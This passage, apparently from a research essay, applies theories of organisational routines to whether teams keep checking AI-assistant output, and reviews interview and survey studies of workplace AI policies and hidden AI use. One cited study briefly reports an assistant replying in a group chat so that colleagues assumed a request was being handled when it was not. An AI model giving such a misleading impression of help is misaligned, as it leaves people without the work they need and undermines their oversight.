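Feldman and colleagues describe an older case of this kind, Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of filing in triplicate. The procedure had seven clearly defined steps but soon became complicated in practice. The people doing the filing had to use their own judgement to make it look in the end as if they had followed the steps in order. The finished files were therefore poor evidence of how the work had gone.

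People may also work around a rule because their purpose differs from that of the person who wrote it. At a Danish research laboratory, the parent university's hiring rules made it hard for the directors to recruit the people they wanted. The directors found workarounds that the university would accept and that still served the laboratory, and trying to satisfy both eventually changed their idea of the laboratory's work. In another case, which Feldman and colleagues cited in 2016, managers tried to introduce controls across an organisation and prompted a wide range of local adaptations that they had not anticipated.

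Artefacts are still important. In 2005 Pentland and Feldman placed them outside the cycle of ideas and actions, which led some readers to think routines could do without them, and Luciana D'Adderio later argued for putting them back inside. This leaves a narrower claim, that designing an artefact can change a routine but does not determine what the routine will be.

### The cycle as an algorithm

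In 2012 Pentland and Feldman, with Markus Becker and Peng Liu, built a computer simulation of the cycle. They represented the ostensive aspect as history, a record of past actions, and a performance as a new sequence of actions. Matsubayashi describes the simulation roughly as follows.

1. The program holds past patterns of action in a "history matrix".
2. It produces a new sequence of actions under the influence of that history.
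3. Any action in the sequence may give way to another one, which the program draws at random from the history matrix. The probability of this replacement is the amount of variation.
4. The program selectively keeps current actions as part of the history. The number of past patterns in the matrix is the amount of retention.
5. The updated history influences the next sequence, and the cycle begins again.

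Adjusting variation and retention let the researchers explain how routines form, why they show inertia, how they change from within and how they can involve learning. The same simple process can produce both stability and change, so there is no need for separate theories of routines that persist and those that don't.

Retention seems to matter because it affects how much a single performance influences the next. Suppose a team's history contains five performances of equal weight, and someone skipped the check in one of them. A fifth of what the next performance draws on then lacks the check. With fifty performances, the share would be only a fiftieth. A single lapse would therefore affect a team with a short history more, but a single good performance would also do more to restore the check.

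The simulation shows that this process can produce the patterns, but not that offices work this way. The simulated history consists of past actions, so an expectation can influence the next performance only if people have already acted on it. This limit matters for shared norms because real colleagues can object the first time somebody skips a step, even if the question has never come up.

### From aspects to performing and patterning

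In a 2016 chapter, Feldman worried that the word "ostensive" had made people think of something that existed apart from action, and she proposed to speak of "performing" and "patterning" instead. Performing means producing actions from a pattern, and patterning means producing a pattern through actions. Nouns suggest that a routine is an object a team has, whereas these verbs require a researcher to ask what people are doing that keeps a pattern going or changes it.

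The new vocabulary suited Pentland, who had been looking for ways to describe routines through actions since the 1990s. In 2007 he and Feldman introduced the narrative network, a diagram that links each action, and whoever performs it, to the actions that come next. Goh and Pentland (2019) used such networks to follow projects at a games company from development to delivery. They defined patterning as forming new paths through the network and dissolving old ones, and found that the patterns changed dramatically as the projects' needs changed.

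The consultants could use a network like this to see whether reports still went from "author drafts" to "colleague opens the sources", or whether most now went straight from drafting to release. They could not tell from the network alone whether anyone minded when the source check was skipped.

### Does the ostensive aspect mean anything definite?

Matsubayashi finds that Feldman and Pentland never settled on one meaning for the ostensive aspect. In 2003 they described it as an abstract idea that could differ between participants. They then said it was not a written procedure, and in 2011 Claus Rerup and Feldman separated it from the broader assumptions and values that organisation scholars call schemata. In the simulation it became a history of actions, and in 2016 Feldman rejected the view that it was cognition. Each step ruled something out, but Matsubayashi thinks that together they left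 the concept less clear. Other researchers have treated it as a general concept, a formal structure or people's subjective understanding.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the terms have changed. They think the field has succeeded partly because it has not held rigidly to its vocabulary, so researchers can adapt the words to new questions. They also think the two vocabularies can coexist. Researchers can say that routines consist of two aspects, or go further and say that routines exist only through performing and patterning.

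That is a reasonable defence of a young field, but it doesn't help someone who has to measure a routine. A researcher could interview the consultants about how they check reports, read the team's handbook or reconstruct what happened to the last fifty reports. The results might disagree, and each could count as the ostensive aspect under one of the definitions in use. A team's idea of its check can also differ from what its members do, and that difference is hard to express if the ostensive aspect is defined as a record of actions. The 2003 definition separates the idea from the actions, so it is more useful for asking whether a team is right to trust its check.

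The move to "patterning" creates a further difficulty. Matsubayashi cites Yamashiro's 2023 criticism that Feldman's 2016 chapter does not specify whose actions make the pattern, and so cannot distinguish an individual's routine from an organisation's. This distinction matters for safeguards because one person's habit of checking may stop when they leave.

### Has rigidity dropped out of view?

Other critics accept that routines change but think that Feldman, Pentland and their followers overemphasise change. They point out that Feldman and Pentland recognised that routines can cause inertia, but that later research has paid this little attention. Feedback from one performance to the next explains gradual adjustment well, but it is less useful for explaining why an organisation that can improve its existing way of working may be unable to adopt a radically different one. Repetition teaches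 people about a particular action, which helps them make small changes to it but is much less useful for replacing it.

Feldman and colleagues had addressed part of this in 2016. They describe routines as "stable for now" and argue that people have to work to achieve that stability, much as someone on a tightrope keeps adjusting to stay upright. Doing the same thing again can be harder than doing something different. They also say that performing a routine makes change from within possible but not inevitable, and concede that focusing on change can look like neglecting stability.

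This reply explains how stability and change can occur together. But a routine that is "stable for now" could last a week or thirty years. Feldman and colleagues say their research is particularly concerned with what could happen, in contrast to studies that predict what is most likely to happen. Someone who wants to know how long a safeguard will last also needs such predictions.

The housing study fits both the view that routines generate change and the view that they resist it. The inventory and the new traffic plan changed how people worked, sometimes considerably, but students still moved in every autumn and staff still inspected their rooms in the spring. Even the redesigned hiring routine kept its basic sequence. The building directors who resisted uniform teams were also trying to preserve an old purpose after the procedure had changed. Feldman presents their resistance as a source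 of further change, though it could equally be evidence of inertia.

Kim and colleagues (2024), whose study Matsubayashi reviews, examined what persisted when medical clinics updated their software. They measured "path coherence", or how far the same person and the same place continued from one action to the next. Paths with high coherence were more likely to survive the update and become part of the new routine. A check that passes from one person to another would have lower coherence by this measure, so it might be more vulnerable to a change of software than a check that one person does alone, even though colleagues can more easily notice when the shared check stops.

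## What do the two accounts predict for teams that use AI, and what would count against them?

The six predictions below are inferences from the work of Nelson and Winter and of Feldman and Pentland, none of whom were writing about AI assistants. If a prediction fails, the theory behind it may be wrong, or it may not extend to eight people and an assistant. Each prediction comes with an observation that would count against it, because otherwise a theory of routines could explain almost any outcome after the event. The figures for the eight consultants are illustrations, not findings.

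### 1. A safeguard left to discretion varies between people and leaves with them

Nelson and Winter expect that where employers leave workers discretion, workers' motives for using it well will differ between tasks and between groups. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* found, through participant observation at a high-tech manufacturer, that even people who share a routine approach it with different intentions. A check that colleagues neither see nor discuss should vary at least as much. If nobody else has learned the check, it should disappear when the person who does it leaves.

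Suppose the eight consultants write equal numbers of reports. Three of them check every claim in 90% of their reports, and the other five do so in 40%. The team then checks (3 × 90 + 5 × 40) / 8 = 58.75% of its reports. If two of the careful three leave and their replacements check 40%, the average falls to (1 × 90 + 7 × 40) / 8 = 46.25%, although the six who stayed check as often as before.

Now suppose the team has a norm of checking 90%, and newcomers who would check 40% if left alone move 80% of the way towards it. They check

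40 + 0.8 × (90 − 40) = 80%

of their reports. Replacing two people who check 90% then lowers the team's average by 2.5 points, compared with 12.5 points when newcomers keep their own habits.

This advantage depends entirely on newcomers adapting to the team, and there are some reasons to expect they would. Levitt and March (1988) held that people in organisations act on a logic of appropriateness, which would lead newcomers to ask what someone in their job is supposed to do. Nelson and Winter describe a more self-interested process, in which veterans who instruct a recruit want a truce at least as favourable to them as the old one, and so discourage ideas that might disturb it. *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication* (Grandinetti, 2022) cites Dionysiou and Tsoukas's argument that people who interact develop at least a minimal shared understanding, which lets them anticipate one another.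 Consultants who spend most of the day alone with an AI assistant would have fewer chances to develop that understanding, so for them 80% could be far too high.

It would count against the prediction if team members who never discussed checking all checked at nearly the same rate, or if the rate held steady after the careful members left. But recruitment could also keep the rate steady, since a firm that hires only former auditors may see no drop because the newcomers bring their profession's norm. A fairer test would compare teams that recruit from the same pool, some with checks that leave a visible trace and others with private checks, and measure how far the checking rate falls in each when its careful members leave.

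### 2. A written policy alone changes little

Pentland and Feldman warned against designing artefacts and hoping that patterns of action would follow, and a policy on AI use is an artefact. One difficulty is that every policy leaves gaps. Grandinetti quotes their view that nobody can specify a routine fully enough for people to carry it out from the specification alone. For example, "Check every factual claim" does not settle whether a forecast counts as a fact, or whether a source needs checking again when it is cited a second time. People are likely to fill such gaps by doing what they already do.

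A policy can have much more effect when it is part of somebody's job. In Nelson and Winter's example of a bank, the financial controls limit theft, and operating them is a major part of many employees' routine work. Similarly, the consultants' policy becomes part of a colleague's job if that colleague has to look for source notes before releasing each report. Nelson and Winter also thought that formal records play an important role in a firm's memory, so a policy alone may still have some effect. For example, a consultant who already wanted to object to unchecked reports could point to the handbook.

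If a firm published a policy without changing training, software, supervision or deadlines, a large and lasting rise in checking would count against this prediction. A rise that faded within a month would be consistent with it. Firms that change only the policy are probably hard to find, because managers who care enough to write one tend to make other changes too. A firm with many offices could test the prediction by sending the policy to half of them first and comparing what people do in each half.

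### 3. Surveys about rules and records of behaviour diverge

Feldman and Pentland distinguish between the routine in principle and the routine in practice. Their distinction gives no reason to expect that what people say in a survey about checking AI output will match a log of the links they opened and the edits they made.

Vanity could also explain a gap, since most people like to appear conscientious, but it should make them overstate how much they check. Nelson and Winter think skilled people make many choices without noticing, so an experienced consultant who glances at the date on every source may not think of this as checking, and may understate how much she does. If some people overstated their checking and others understated it, this would favour the explanation from routines, whereas vanity would be enough to explain the gap if everyone overstated.

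Close agreement between each person's answers and the records would count against the prediction, but agreement between the averages would not be enough. If three consultants check 90% of their reports and five check 40%, all eight might say that they check about 60%. The average of their answers would nearly match the records, even though each answer would be wrong by 20 or 30 percentage points.

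According to Nelson and Winter, one sign of a settled routine is that members are rarely surprised by one another's behaviour. In a survey, asking the consultants whether they would be surprised if a colleague released a report without source notes would therefore reveal more about what they expect to happen than asking them what the rule is.

### 4. People work around a safeguard that shifts work or power without settling the conflict

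When a team introduces a source check, a report's author may spend an afternoon on it, while much of the benefit goes to the client and to colleagues who would otherwise share the blame for an error. If the check includes a sign-off, one consultant can also delay another's report. Nelson and Winter would expect people to resist such changes as threats to the existing truce, even when the changes seem obvious and easy to an outsider.

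Open refusal would threaten the truce too, so people may prefer to follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. An author might send the reviewer forty claims an hour before the deadline, or call a report a "working draft" so that the rule doesn't apply. The building directors in Feldman's housing study did something similar when they bypassed a hiring process that no longer produced the teams they wanted.

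Suppose a firm imposed a sign-off that took authors half a day per report, without negotiating the terms. If authors were still carrying it out in full a year later, this would count against the prediction. Workarounds would not be enough to confirm it, because people avoid tedious tasks whether or not they feel wronged. Giving authors paid time for checking would not show whether inconvenience or grievance was the cause, since it would remove both. A more informative test would compare teams in which the sign-off takes equally long but different people perform it. If workarounds were common where the reviewer was a rival for promotion, and rare where everyone accepted the reviewer's authority, conflict would be the more likely cause.

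### 5. Practice makes a safeguard easier to perform and harder to explain, so its form can outlive its purpose

Someone learning to check reports has to think about each step. In *Skills*, Nelson and Winter describe needing to pay less attention to details as a welcome sign that a learner is succeeding. But people often find it hard to explain what they now do without thinking, and Cohen and Bacdayan's card game suggests that this applies to joint routines as well as individual skills.

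The reason for a check can also get lost when one person teaches it to another. In *The long and winding road*, Davies, Frederiksen and colleagues studied how England's Highways Agency created a new routine and spread it across its sites. They cite earlier work that distinguishes templates, which contain knowledge of how things work, from principles, which explain why. They also report that organisations are commonly advised to copy a working template exactly before adapting it, because changing complex and poorly understood routines can cause unexpected problems. A newcomer who learns a check by copying a colleague could likewise learn how to do it without learning why.

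Suppose the consultants began tracing claims because their assistant sometimes invented sources, and they became quick at confirming that each source existed. A later version of the assistant cites real sources but sometimes presents an old figure as current. The team could keep checking that every source exists and fill in all the notes on time, but miss the outdated figures.

The *Cambridge Handbook of Routine Dynamics*, which Feldman and Pentland edited with four colleagues, however, cites John Dewey's distinction between intelligent habit and "dead or mindless habit", and treats dead routines as a pathological extreme. On this view, other routines involve emotion, reflection and morality. If so, people who check reports every week may keep thinking about what the check is for.

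The claim that a safeguard's form *can* outlive its purpose is almost impossible to refute. A more testable version is that experienced checkers work faster than recent recruits, but are worse at explaining what each step is for and no better at catching a kind of error that was rare when they learned. A researcher could plant errors of that kind, such as out-of-date figures, in drafts. If the experienced checkers explained the steps just as well as the recruits and caught more of the planted errors, this version would be wrong.

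### 6. Repeated exceptions lower the norm unless someone repairs it

If busy consultants release reports without the check often enough and nothing happens, colleagues will come to expect it. Feldman and Pentland hold that performances of a routine change people's idea of it, and Nelson and Winter hold that members can adapt to rule-breaking and allow for it.

Let Nₜ be the percentage of reports that team members expect one another to check in quarter t, and Pₜ the percentage they actually check. Suppose that practice is always 10 points below the norm, and that the norm moves halfway towards practice each quarter:

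Pₜ = Nₜ − 10

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + ½(Pₜ − Nₜ) = Nₜ − 5

A norm that starts at 90% falls by 5 points a quarter, reaching 70% after a year, while practice falls from 80% to 60%. The team misses its current standard by 10 points all year, so a manager who looked only at that gap would not notice the decline. Nelson and Winter feared such slow changes, partly because people may respond with "symptomatic relief" that does not change the underlying trend. For example, the consultants might correct one report after a client complained but keep skipping checks.

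The same pressure that had protected the check from turnover would then pull newcomers towards the lower standard. If the norm had fallen to 70% and newcomers still moved 80% of the way towards it, one who would check 40% alone would check 64%, and one who arrived checking 90% would drop to 74%.

Early repair would take less effort. If somebody restored 5 points each quarter, the norm would stay at 90%, while a team that waited a year would have 20 points to recover. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people fall short of the norm, whatever its level. If practice stayed at 80% instead, the norm would fall towards 80% and level off, reaching about 80.6% after four quarters.

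A team would count against this prediction if its members made exceptions all year and nobody repaired the norm, but they still objected to a skipped check as strongly as at the start. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as repair, such as a colleague's objection or a discussion at a team meeting. Otherwise, whenever a norm held, they could claim someone must have repaired it without their noticing.

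### When people and tools stay the same

The two accounts differ most over a team in which nothing obvious changes. If the same eight consultants use the same version of the assistant for similar clients all year, Nelson and Winter's account predicts that they will check reports in December much as they did in January. Feldman and Pentland's account predicts continuing change. Grandinetti notes that Feldman thinks the wind is a better metaphor for routines than genes. A fall in the norm from 90% to 70% over the year would easily fit Feldman and Pentland's account. It would be harder for Nelson and Winter's to explain unless something else, such as a heavier workload, had caused it.

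If Nelson and Winter are right, the consultants can set up their check carefully and review it when somebody leaves or the software changes. If Feldman and Pentland are right, the consultants also need to review it even when nothing seems to have changed.

Both pairs qualified their claims in ways that make the disagreement harder to test. Nelson and Winter expected a routine's results to be "statistically stable and within the expected range", but accepted that behaviour could vary from day to day because a routine can include different responses to different signals. In their later paper with Becker and colleagues, they described routines as one of the keys to understanding organisational change.

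Pentland and Feldman wrote in 2005 that a routine can look largely stable from a distance but change continuously when observed closely. Grandinetti finds this inconsistent with their own approach, in which routines are visible only as actions and only from close up. Their claim would also let supporters of both accounts cite the same year of the consultants' work as evidence. From a distance, the consultants would still be drafting, checking and releasing reports, but a closer look might show that hardly anyone opened the sources any more.

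A fair test therefore has to fix the level of detail beforehand. For the consultants, the most useful measure is probably the share of reports for which somebody opens the sources between the assistant's draft and the report's release. That share should stay constant, apart from chance variation, if Nelson and Winter are right, and change if Feldman and Pentland are right. Differences from one report to the next would not distinguish the two accounts, since both allow for them.

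*The (N)Ever-Changing World* applied this kind of test to invoice processing in four organisations and found that the probabilities changed within five months, which favours Feldman and Pentland. It does not show whether protective steps became rarer. One reason to fear that they might is Nelson and Winter's argument that undirected change in one part of a tightly interdependent system is unlikely to improve the whole. The invoice study also found that more automation increases variation in some circumstances, so an AI assistant will not necessarily make a team's work more uniform.

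Pentland, Vaast and Wolf (2020), in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, see the growing supply of digital trace data as an unprecedented opportunity to analyse how processes change. Logs from documents and chats could provide such data on a team's checks, but a small team would produce it slowly. If the consultants release 50 reports a quarter and the true rate of checking is 80%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 16 points between two quarters. The consultants could not detect a 5-point fall between quarters, and even a fall from 80% to 60% over a year would only just stand out. Researchers would need data from many teams, or from one team over several years, during which vendors may well update the assistant.

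## How far does practice inside teams follow the rules on AI?

Most recent research on AI at work relies on interviews and surveys, so it cannot provide the long records of checking needed to decide between the two accounts of routines. Interviews are better at showing whether people know the rules, whether they find them workable and what they say they do instead. In several organisations studied in 2025 and 2026, what people said they did differed widely from the official rules.

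### Three software organisations

Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Between Policy and Practice*, interviewed 17 people at three German organisations between March and May 2025 and read the organisations' internal guidance on AI. All three names are invented. Dinoco is a large car maker, where the researchers studied a software site of about 450 people. GMT develops software for outside clients and has about 150 employees. Insight Inc. is a consultancy that coaches software teams and has eight employees.

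GMT had by far the most detailed rules. It kept a list of approved tools, classified them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act and had an internal expert group assess new ones. Before anyone could use something an AI tool had generated, two authorised people had to review it independently and approve it by email. A developer who accepted twenty AI suggestions in a day would have needed forty approvals. Neumann and colleagues judge the rule unworkable for this reason, but they don't report how often people followed it.

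GMT's policy also required at least two training sessions a year on AI applications and the law. Some interviewees didn't know about the sessions, and others said the trainers only explained the guideline. The tool GMT's staff used most was ChatGPT, which the company had not approved.

Dinoco had not approved ChatGPT either, but under an informal agreement developers used it in their "private time". Several interviewees said they used the paid version for work. This arrangement closely resembles what Nelson and Winter call a truce. The compliance department could keep its list of approved tools while developers kept using ChatGPT, as long as nobody insisted on settling whether it was allowed.

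Insight Inc. paid for ChatGPT accounts but had no comparable system of rules. One of its coaches said that without formal guidelines, people often relied on personal judgement, experience or informal principles. As a safeguard, some employees switched to private accounts for sensitive topics to keep the data separate, but this also meant that colleagues could not see how they handled it.

ChatGPT was the most-used tool in all three organisations, even though only the smallest had licensed it. This fits the prediction that a written policy alone changes little, but supports it only weakly, because nobody measured what people did before the policies existed. GMT's rules did have some effect, since staff complained that having to get models evaluated before using them discouraged experiments. People's avoidance of the two-person review is also weak support for the prediction about workarounds,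 because the review was so inconvenient that they would probably have avoided it even without any conflict over work or power.

### People who don't know the rule

Policies can also fail because people have never heard of them. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, analysed 98 interviews from a software organisation, nearly all with members of eleven teams. One employee conducted all the interviews between July and September 2026 and asked 65 people whether they knew of any policy on AI tools and data handling. Of these, 41 knew of none, 18 knew one existed but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. Frequent users were hardly better informed. Among the 36 who used AI most, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear about its details, compared with 28 of the other 29.

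These figures measure awareness of a policy, and Verì does not establish whether one existed. The question also had no answer option for people who knew the policy and broke it, and the interviewer was a colleague, so even the six cannot be counted as compliant. Still, the study suggests a simpler obstacle than gaps in a written policy, since most of these employees may never have read enough of one to notice its gaps.

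Before the main interviews, twelve people took part in a separate round to identify priorities. Five had questions about company rules, and four pointed to the lack of a shared position in their team. So at least some employees wanted a team norm as well as a company policy.

Staff sometimes adopt AI before their organisation has a policy on it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One of them, from a national ministry, reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing the relevant policies. Staff will have formed their own habits by the time those policies are ready, and both accounts of routines imply that displacing these habits will be harder than guiding people who have none.

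### An assistant that each person defines privately

Even when a whole team adopts the same assistant, its members may disagree about how to treat it. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams that had an assistant in their chats and documents, chosen to include both supporters and critics. One participant insisted that the assistant was not a teammate because teammates are human. Another participant's team gave it a name and female pronouns and said it had a soul. Participants also disagreed about whether it should comment on people's behaviour. One was impressed when it privately objected to public criticism, while another was alarmed when it privately rebuked a colleague for a sarcastic joke.

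Qadri and colleagues describe these as fragmented, individual negotiations over what the assistant was and what it could properly do. People also devised their own safeguards individually. One person learned to ignore its output, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats it could not read. A few teams did set limits together. One treated the assistant like a new employee and gave it only low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chats, where members could correct its mistakes.

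The assistant could send private messages only to people on a list, but even this did not always protect their choices. One participant who received such messages couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The software could enforce the list, but someone still had to write it and explain it to the team.

Another participant described a problem that could directly weaken a shared norm. When somebody asked for help in the group chat and the assistant replied, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the request, although the assistant was not helping. Colleagues may not notice a skipped step if an assistant's reply makes it look complete.

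One participant wanted a code of conduct for AI agents, like the one for employees. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams negotiate such protocols themselves. GMT may be an example of why this matters, since its reviewers and developers would probably not have agreed to two emails for every piece of generated code.

### Checking before release in Kenya and Nigeria

In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) found much more regular checking. They interviewed 27 workers from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Participants said that drafting with AI was usually easy, and that most of the important work went into making a draft fit to send to a client. The researchers call this "release work".

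A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and cross-checked the answers before using them. A sales manager found that ChatGPT's links led to missing pages, and looked for other sources that could support its claims. A librarian at a Kenyan law firm used the official gazette and the government printers to check whether Parliament had changed a law. A partner at the firm told staff to treat AI as a starting point and go back to the statutes and other primary sources.

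The law firm's check is an organisational routine, because the lawyers' work depends on what the librarian finds. The financial consultant's check is closer to a personal habit. Abdulhamid and colleagues say that one worker can do release work without coordinating with anyone. They say this was common in their sample, in which 12 of the 27 participants owned or had founded their business. Checking had become regular, but much of it still depended on one person deciding to do it.

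These checks may have seemed to work better than GMT's for several reasons. Most participants dealt with clients themselves, and many owned the business, so they would suffer personally if a client found a mistake. They also checked work just before it left the business, whereas GMT wanted two approvals for every piece of AI output, including code that a developer might soon delete. Checking only before release takes far less work, and the person doing the check can see its purpose.

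The law firm had a further advantage, because AI drafts probably entered an existing routine that was already someone's job. Its partner described the librarian's work as an established practice. In a team exercise, the lawyers had also found so many problems in the law an AI tool quoted that one associate lost confidence in the tool. Nelson and Winter's account suggests that a check will last longer when it is part of somebody's job and colleagues have learned it through shared experience.

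Errors were also easier to find in 2023. One participant used a version of ChatGPT whose knowledge ended in September 2021, and participants complained of invented references and answers based on American law. People have less reason to check an assistant that is usually right, so these checking habits may have weakened since.

The studies' designs may explain part of the contrast. Neumann and colleagues compared practice with written rules, whereas Abdulhamid and colleagues asked people how they worked. The first approach cannot find a shortfall in a business without written rules, and in the second, interviewees may have wanted to appear careful. The two studies therefore cannot show that the African businesses checked a larger share of their AI output than the German ones did. They do suggest that people accept a check more readily when it protects something they would be held responsible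 for.

### What surveys of AI rules measure

Executives who took Robert Pozen's productivity classes at MIT were often unsure what their companies' rules let them do with AI. Pozen's *Who Should Write the Rules* sets out four questions that 348 business professionals then answered. The main results appeared in *For AI Productivity Gains, Let Team Leaders Write the Rules*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

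The consulting firm KPMG regularly surveys leaders of US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?* (Dunham, 2026) reports on the survey for the third quarter of 2026, which had 314 respondents, and on a Gallup survey of employees.

| Source and respondents | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 348 professionals | Should headquarters set overall standards and teams define their own rules within them? | 72% agreed | Opinion about who ought to make the rules |
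| The same 348 | Do corporate AI rules reflect the realities of my team's work? | 47% agreed, 31% were neutral, 22% disagreed | Opinion of existing rules |
| The same 348 | Will letting teams set their own rules increase both adoption and responsible use? | 63% agreed | A forecast |
| Dunham on KPMG, 314 leaders | Is the organisation developing role-specific guidelines for working with AI agents? | 55%, up from 21% a year earlier | Leaders' account of rules in preparation |
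| The same 314 | Has the organisation defined high-risk uses in which agents may not decide alone? | 49% | Leaders' account of existing rules |
| Dunham on Gallup, US employees | Has the organisation communicated a clear plan for integrating AI? | 25% in May 2026 | What employees say they have heard |

None of these questions measures what people do. Leaders and employees at the same company can truthfully give different answers, because leaders may be developing guidelines that employees haven't heard about. But the difference between KPMG's 55% and Gallup's 25% doesn't measure this gap, because KPMG asked about guidelines at very large companies and Gallup asked employees in general about a plan.

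The MIT survey is good evidence that many professionals want teams to have a say, but its questions combine separate claims. Someone who strongly wanted corporate standards and didn't much mind who wrote the detailed rules could have agreed with the statement that 72% endorsed. The 63% were predicting that team rules would help. The article uses their answers to support its claim that delegating to team leaders is a precondition for using AI productively and responsibly, but an opinion survey cannot establish this.

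Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the share of KPMG's respondents who trusted their organisation's ability to govern AI rose from 57% to 73%. Some of the rise may reflect who answered, since KPMG (2026) had only 204 respondents in the second quarter. Leaders also have limited means of knowing whether staff follow the rules. In the third-quarter survey, 70% of organisations had dashboards for monitoring AI. These might show how people use approved tools, but would probably miss a developer's use of a private ChatGPT account.

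These surveys cannot test the prediction that people's answers diverge from their behaviour, because they include no records of that behaviour. The company that Qadri and colleagues studied might have been able to provide such records, since the teams and their assistant exchanged more than 41,000 messages in five months. But several participants already felt that the assistant was watching them, and one suspected that colleagues were using the team chat less because of it. If researchers announced that they would examine the logs, more conversations might move out of the chat.

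### Why people hide their use of AI

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, ran an experiment with 961 full-time US knowledge workers between 30 March and 7 April 2026. They all rated the same email, a summary of a business proposal by a hypothetical colleague, with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. The control note did not mention AI. The other versions disclosed AI use, in varying detail and with different reasons for it.

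Participants who read that the colleague had used AI rated them as ten times lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them to a senior leader for a high-visibility project. The email was identical, so its quality cannot explain the difference. "Ten times lazier" may exaggerate the effect, because it could describe a rise from 2% to 20% or one from 5% to 50%. The 24-point difference is large and easier to interpret.

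The reason the colleague gave for using AI made a small difference. When the reason in the note was that AI had saved the colleague time, 45% of participants rated the colleague's effort favourably and 43% would recommend the colleague. When the reason was to support the team and the client, these figures rose to 56% and 51%. Both groups still rated the colleague well below the one who had not mentioned AI.

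Atlassian also asked participants about attitudes to AI in their own teams. The laziness penalty almost disappeared among those whose workplaces celebrated AI use, and Atlassian concludes that companies should change their culture. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned participants to workplaces at random. Workplaces that celebrate AI are more common in technology, where people have used it for longer, so familiarity could explain the result. The conclusion also suits Atlassian, which sells software for teams. Celebrating AI use might not make people more careful.

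In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. But people who are open about using ChatGPT in general can still leave it out of the note attached to a particular report. People who conceal their AI use at work may also be reluctant to admit it in a survey. The experiment shows that people have an incentive to keep quiet, but it didn't measure how many do.

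Restrictive rules add to the incentive to hide AI use, because a developer who used an unapproved tool could not disclose it without admitting a breach. Some of Neumann and colleagues' interviewees worried that supervisors would ask uncomfortable questions about AI use, especially if it had produced nothing useful. People can also hide their AI use from clients and audiences. One business founder in Abdulhamid and colleagues' study reworded AI text until it would be difficult or impossible for people to recognise. A trainer added so much material to AI-written manuals that they could pass as the trainer's own work. Such people may check their work thoroughly and still hide how they produced it.

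### How hiding keeps a norm from forming

Hiding AI use is a problem for safeguards because norms, as Bicchieri defines them, depend on what people expect of one another. If consultants hide that an AI assistant drafted their reports, colleagues cannot learn how the consultants checked its claims. They also cannot object when someone skips the check, because they don't know there was anything to check.

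Suppose the eight consultants release 40 AI-drafted reports in a quarter and skip the source check on 12 of them. They disclose the assistant's role in only 10 of the 40, and skip the check equally often whether or not they disclose. Colleagues have a chance to notice only three of the 12 omissions. If the consultants who skip the most checks are also the least likely to disclose, colleagues may notice none. Colleagues might then believe that everyone who uses the assistant checks its work, and this belief could sustain the norm until a client's complaint revealed the skipped checks.

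When others conceal their AI use, the penalty for using it can also fall on the author who checks its output. A note such as "the assistant's figure, confirmed in the company's annual report" shows colleagues that the author checked a claim, but also that the author used AI. If they react like Atlassian's participants, they will think less of this author than of one who neither checked the claim nor disclosed using AI. The consultants could avoid this by requiring source notes for every report, whether a person or an assistant drafted it. The notes would then not reveal AI use, and the team could share a norm of checking without first agreeing on disclosure.

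People can share a norm about something they hide from outsiders, as Dinoco's developers did with their "private time". That norm let them keep using ChatGPT but made safeguards harder to discuss, because a team can't easily ask the compliance department which customer data to keep out of a tool its members officially don't use for work.

### When generative AI enters an existing routine

People who use AI together on a shared screen cannot hide it from one another. Building on the research tradition that grew from Feldman and Pentland's work, Chu, Baxter and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on Artistic Innovation Routines*, studied a Chinese live-show producer with more than 300 in-house professionals. Between March and November 2023 they conducted 34 interviews, observed 14 management meetings and watched three people work at their desks, so they had some direct evidence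 of practice as well as people's descriptions of it.

After some designers had tried generative AI successfully, managers announced in March 2023 that staff could use it widely. Until then, designers had taken notes in meetings and spent days or weeks turning a director's ideas into drawings, and sometimes the director had forgotten the ideas or moved on by the time they finished. With AI, they could enter prompts during the meeting and discuss the images immediately.

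Technicians had rarely attended these meetings, because the discussions were long and gave them little to assess. Now they could look at an image and object at once if the design was unrealistic. In one meeting, an AI image showed a stage with a pond five centimetres deep. The group soon discussed whether the pond left room for a video floor, how fast the stage could rotate, and how to arrange the electricity around the water.

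Chu and colleagues conclude that the ostensive aspect of the routine had changed. People used to work out the artistic problem, the artistic solution and the technical solution in a set order, but now they could explore all three in one meeting. Senior staff agreed when the researchers returned in October 2024. Managers had encouraged the use of AI, but nobody had redesigned the process from above. The change came from how people used the tool, as Feldman and Pentland would expect. Nelson and Winter could also explain it, since a new tool is an obvious reason for a routine to change.

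The study suggests how a team could gain or lose a safeguard without deciding to, although it did not examine safeguards. The technicians raised objections earlier than before, when it was easier to act on them. Another change may have removed a check. One designer used to give images to a colleague to arrange into slides, but began making the first version of the slides alone with AI. The designer preferred the result because it was closer to the original idea, but handing work over gives a second person a chance to spot mistakes. If their assistant took over a similar step, the consultants could lose such a check while still following every rule in their handbook.

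Teams may also protect some kinds of work more than others. *My House, My Rules* (2026), a master's thesis by Han and Teuber, is based on 14 interviews at IKEA and Ericsson and also uses the distinction between ostensive and performative aspects. Interviewees at both companies accepted AI for peripheral tasks but defended the work most closely tied to their identity. If consultants did the same, they might check an AI-written recommendation much more closely than the table of competitors' prices on which it was based.

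## Does individual checking last when the assistant is usually right?

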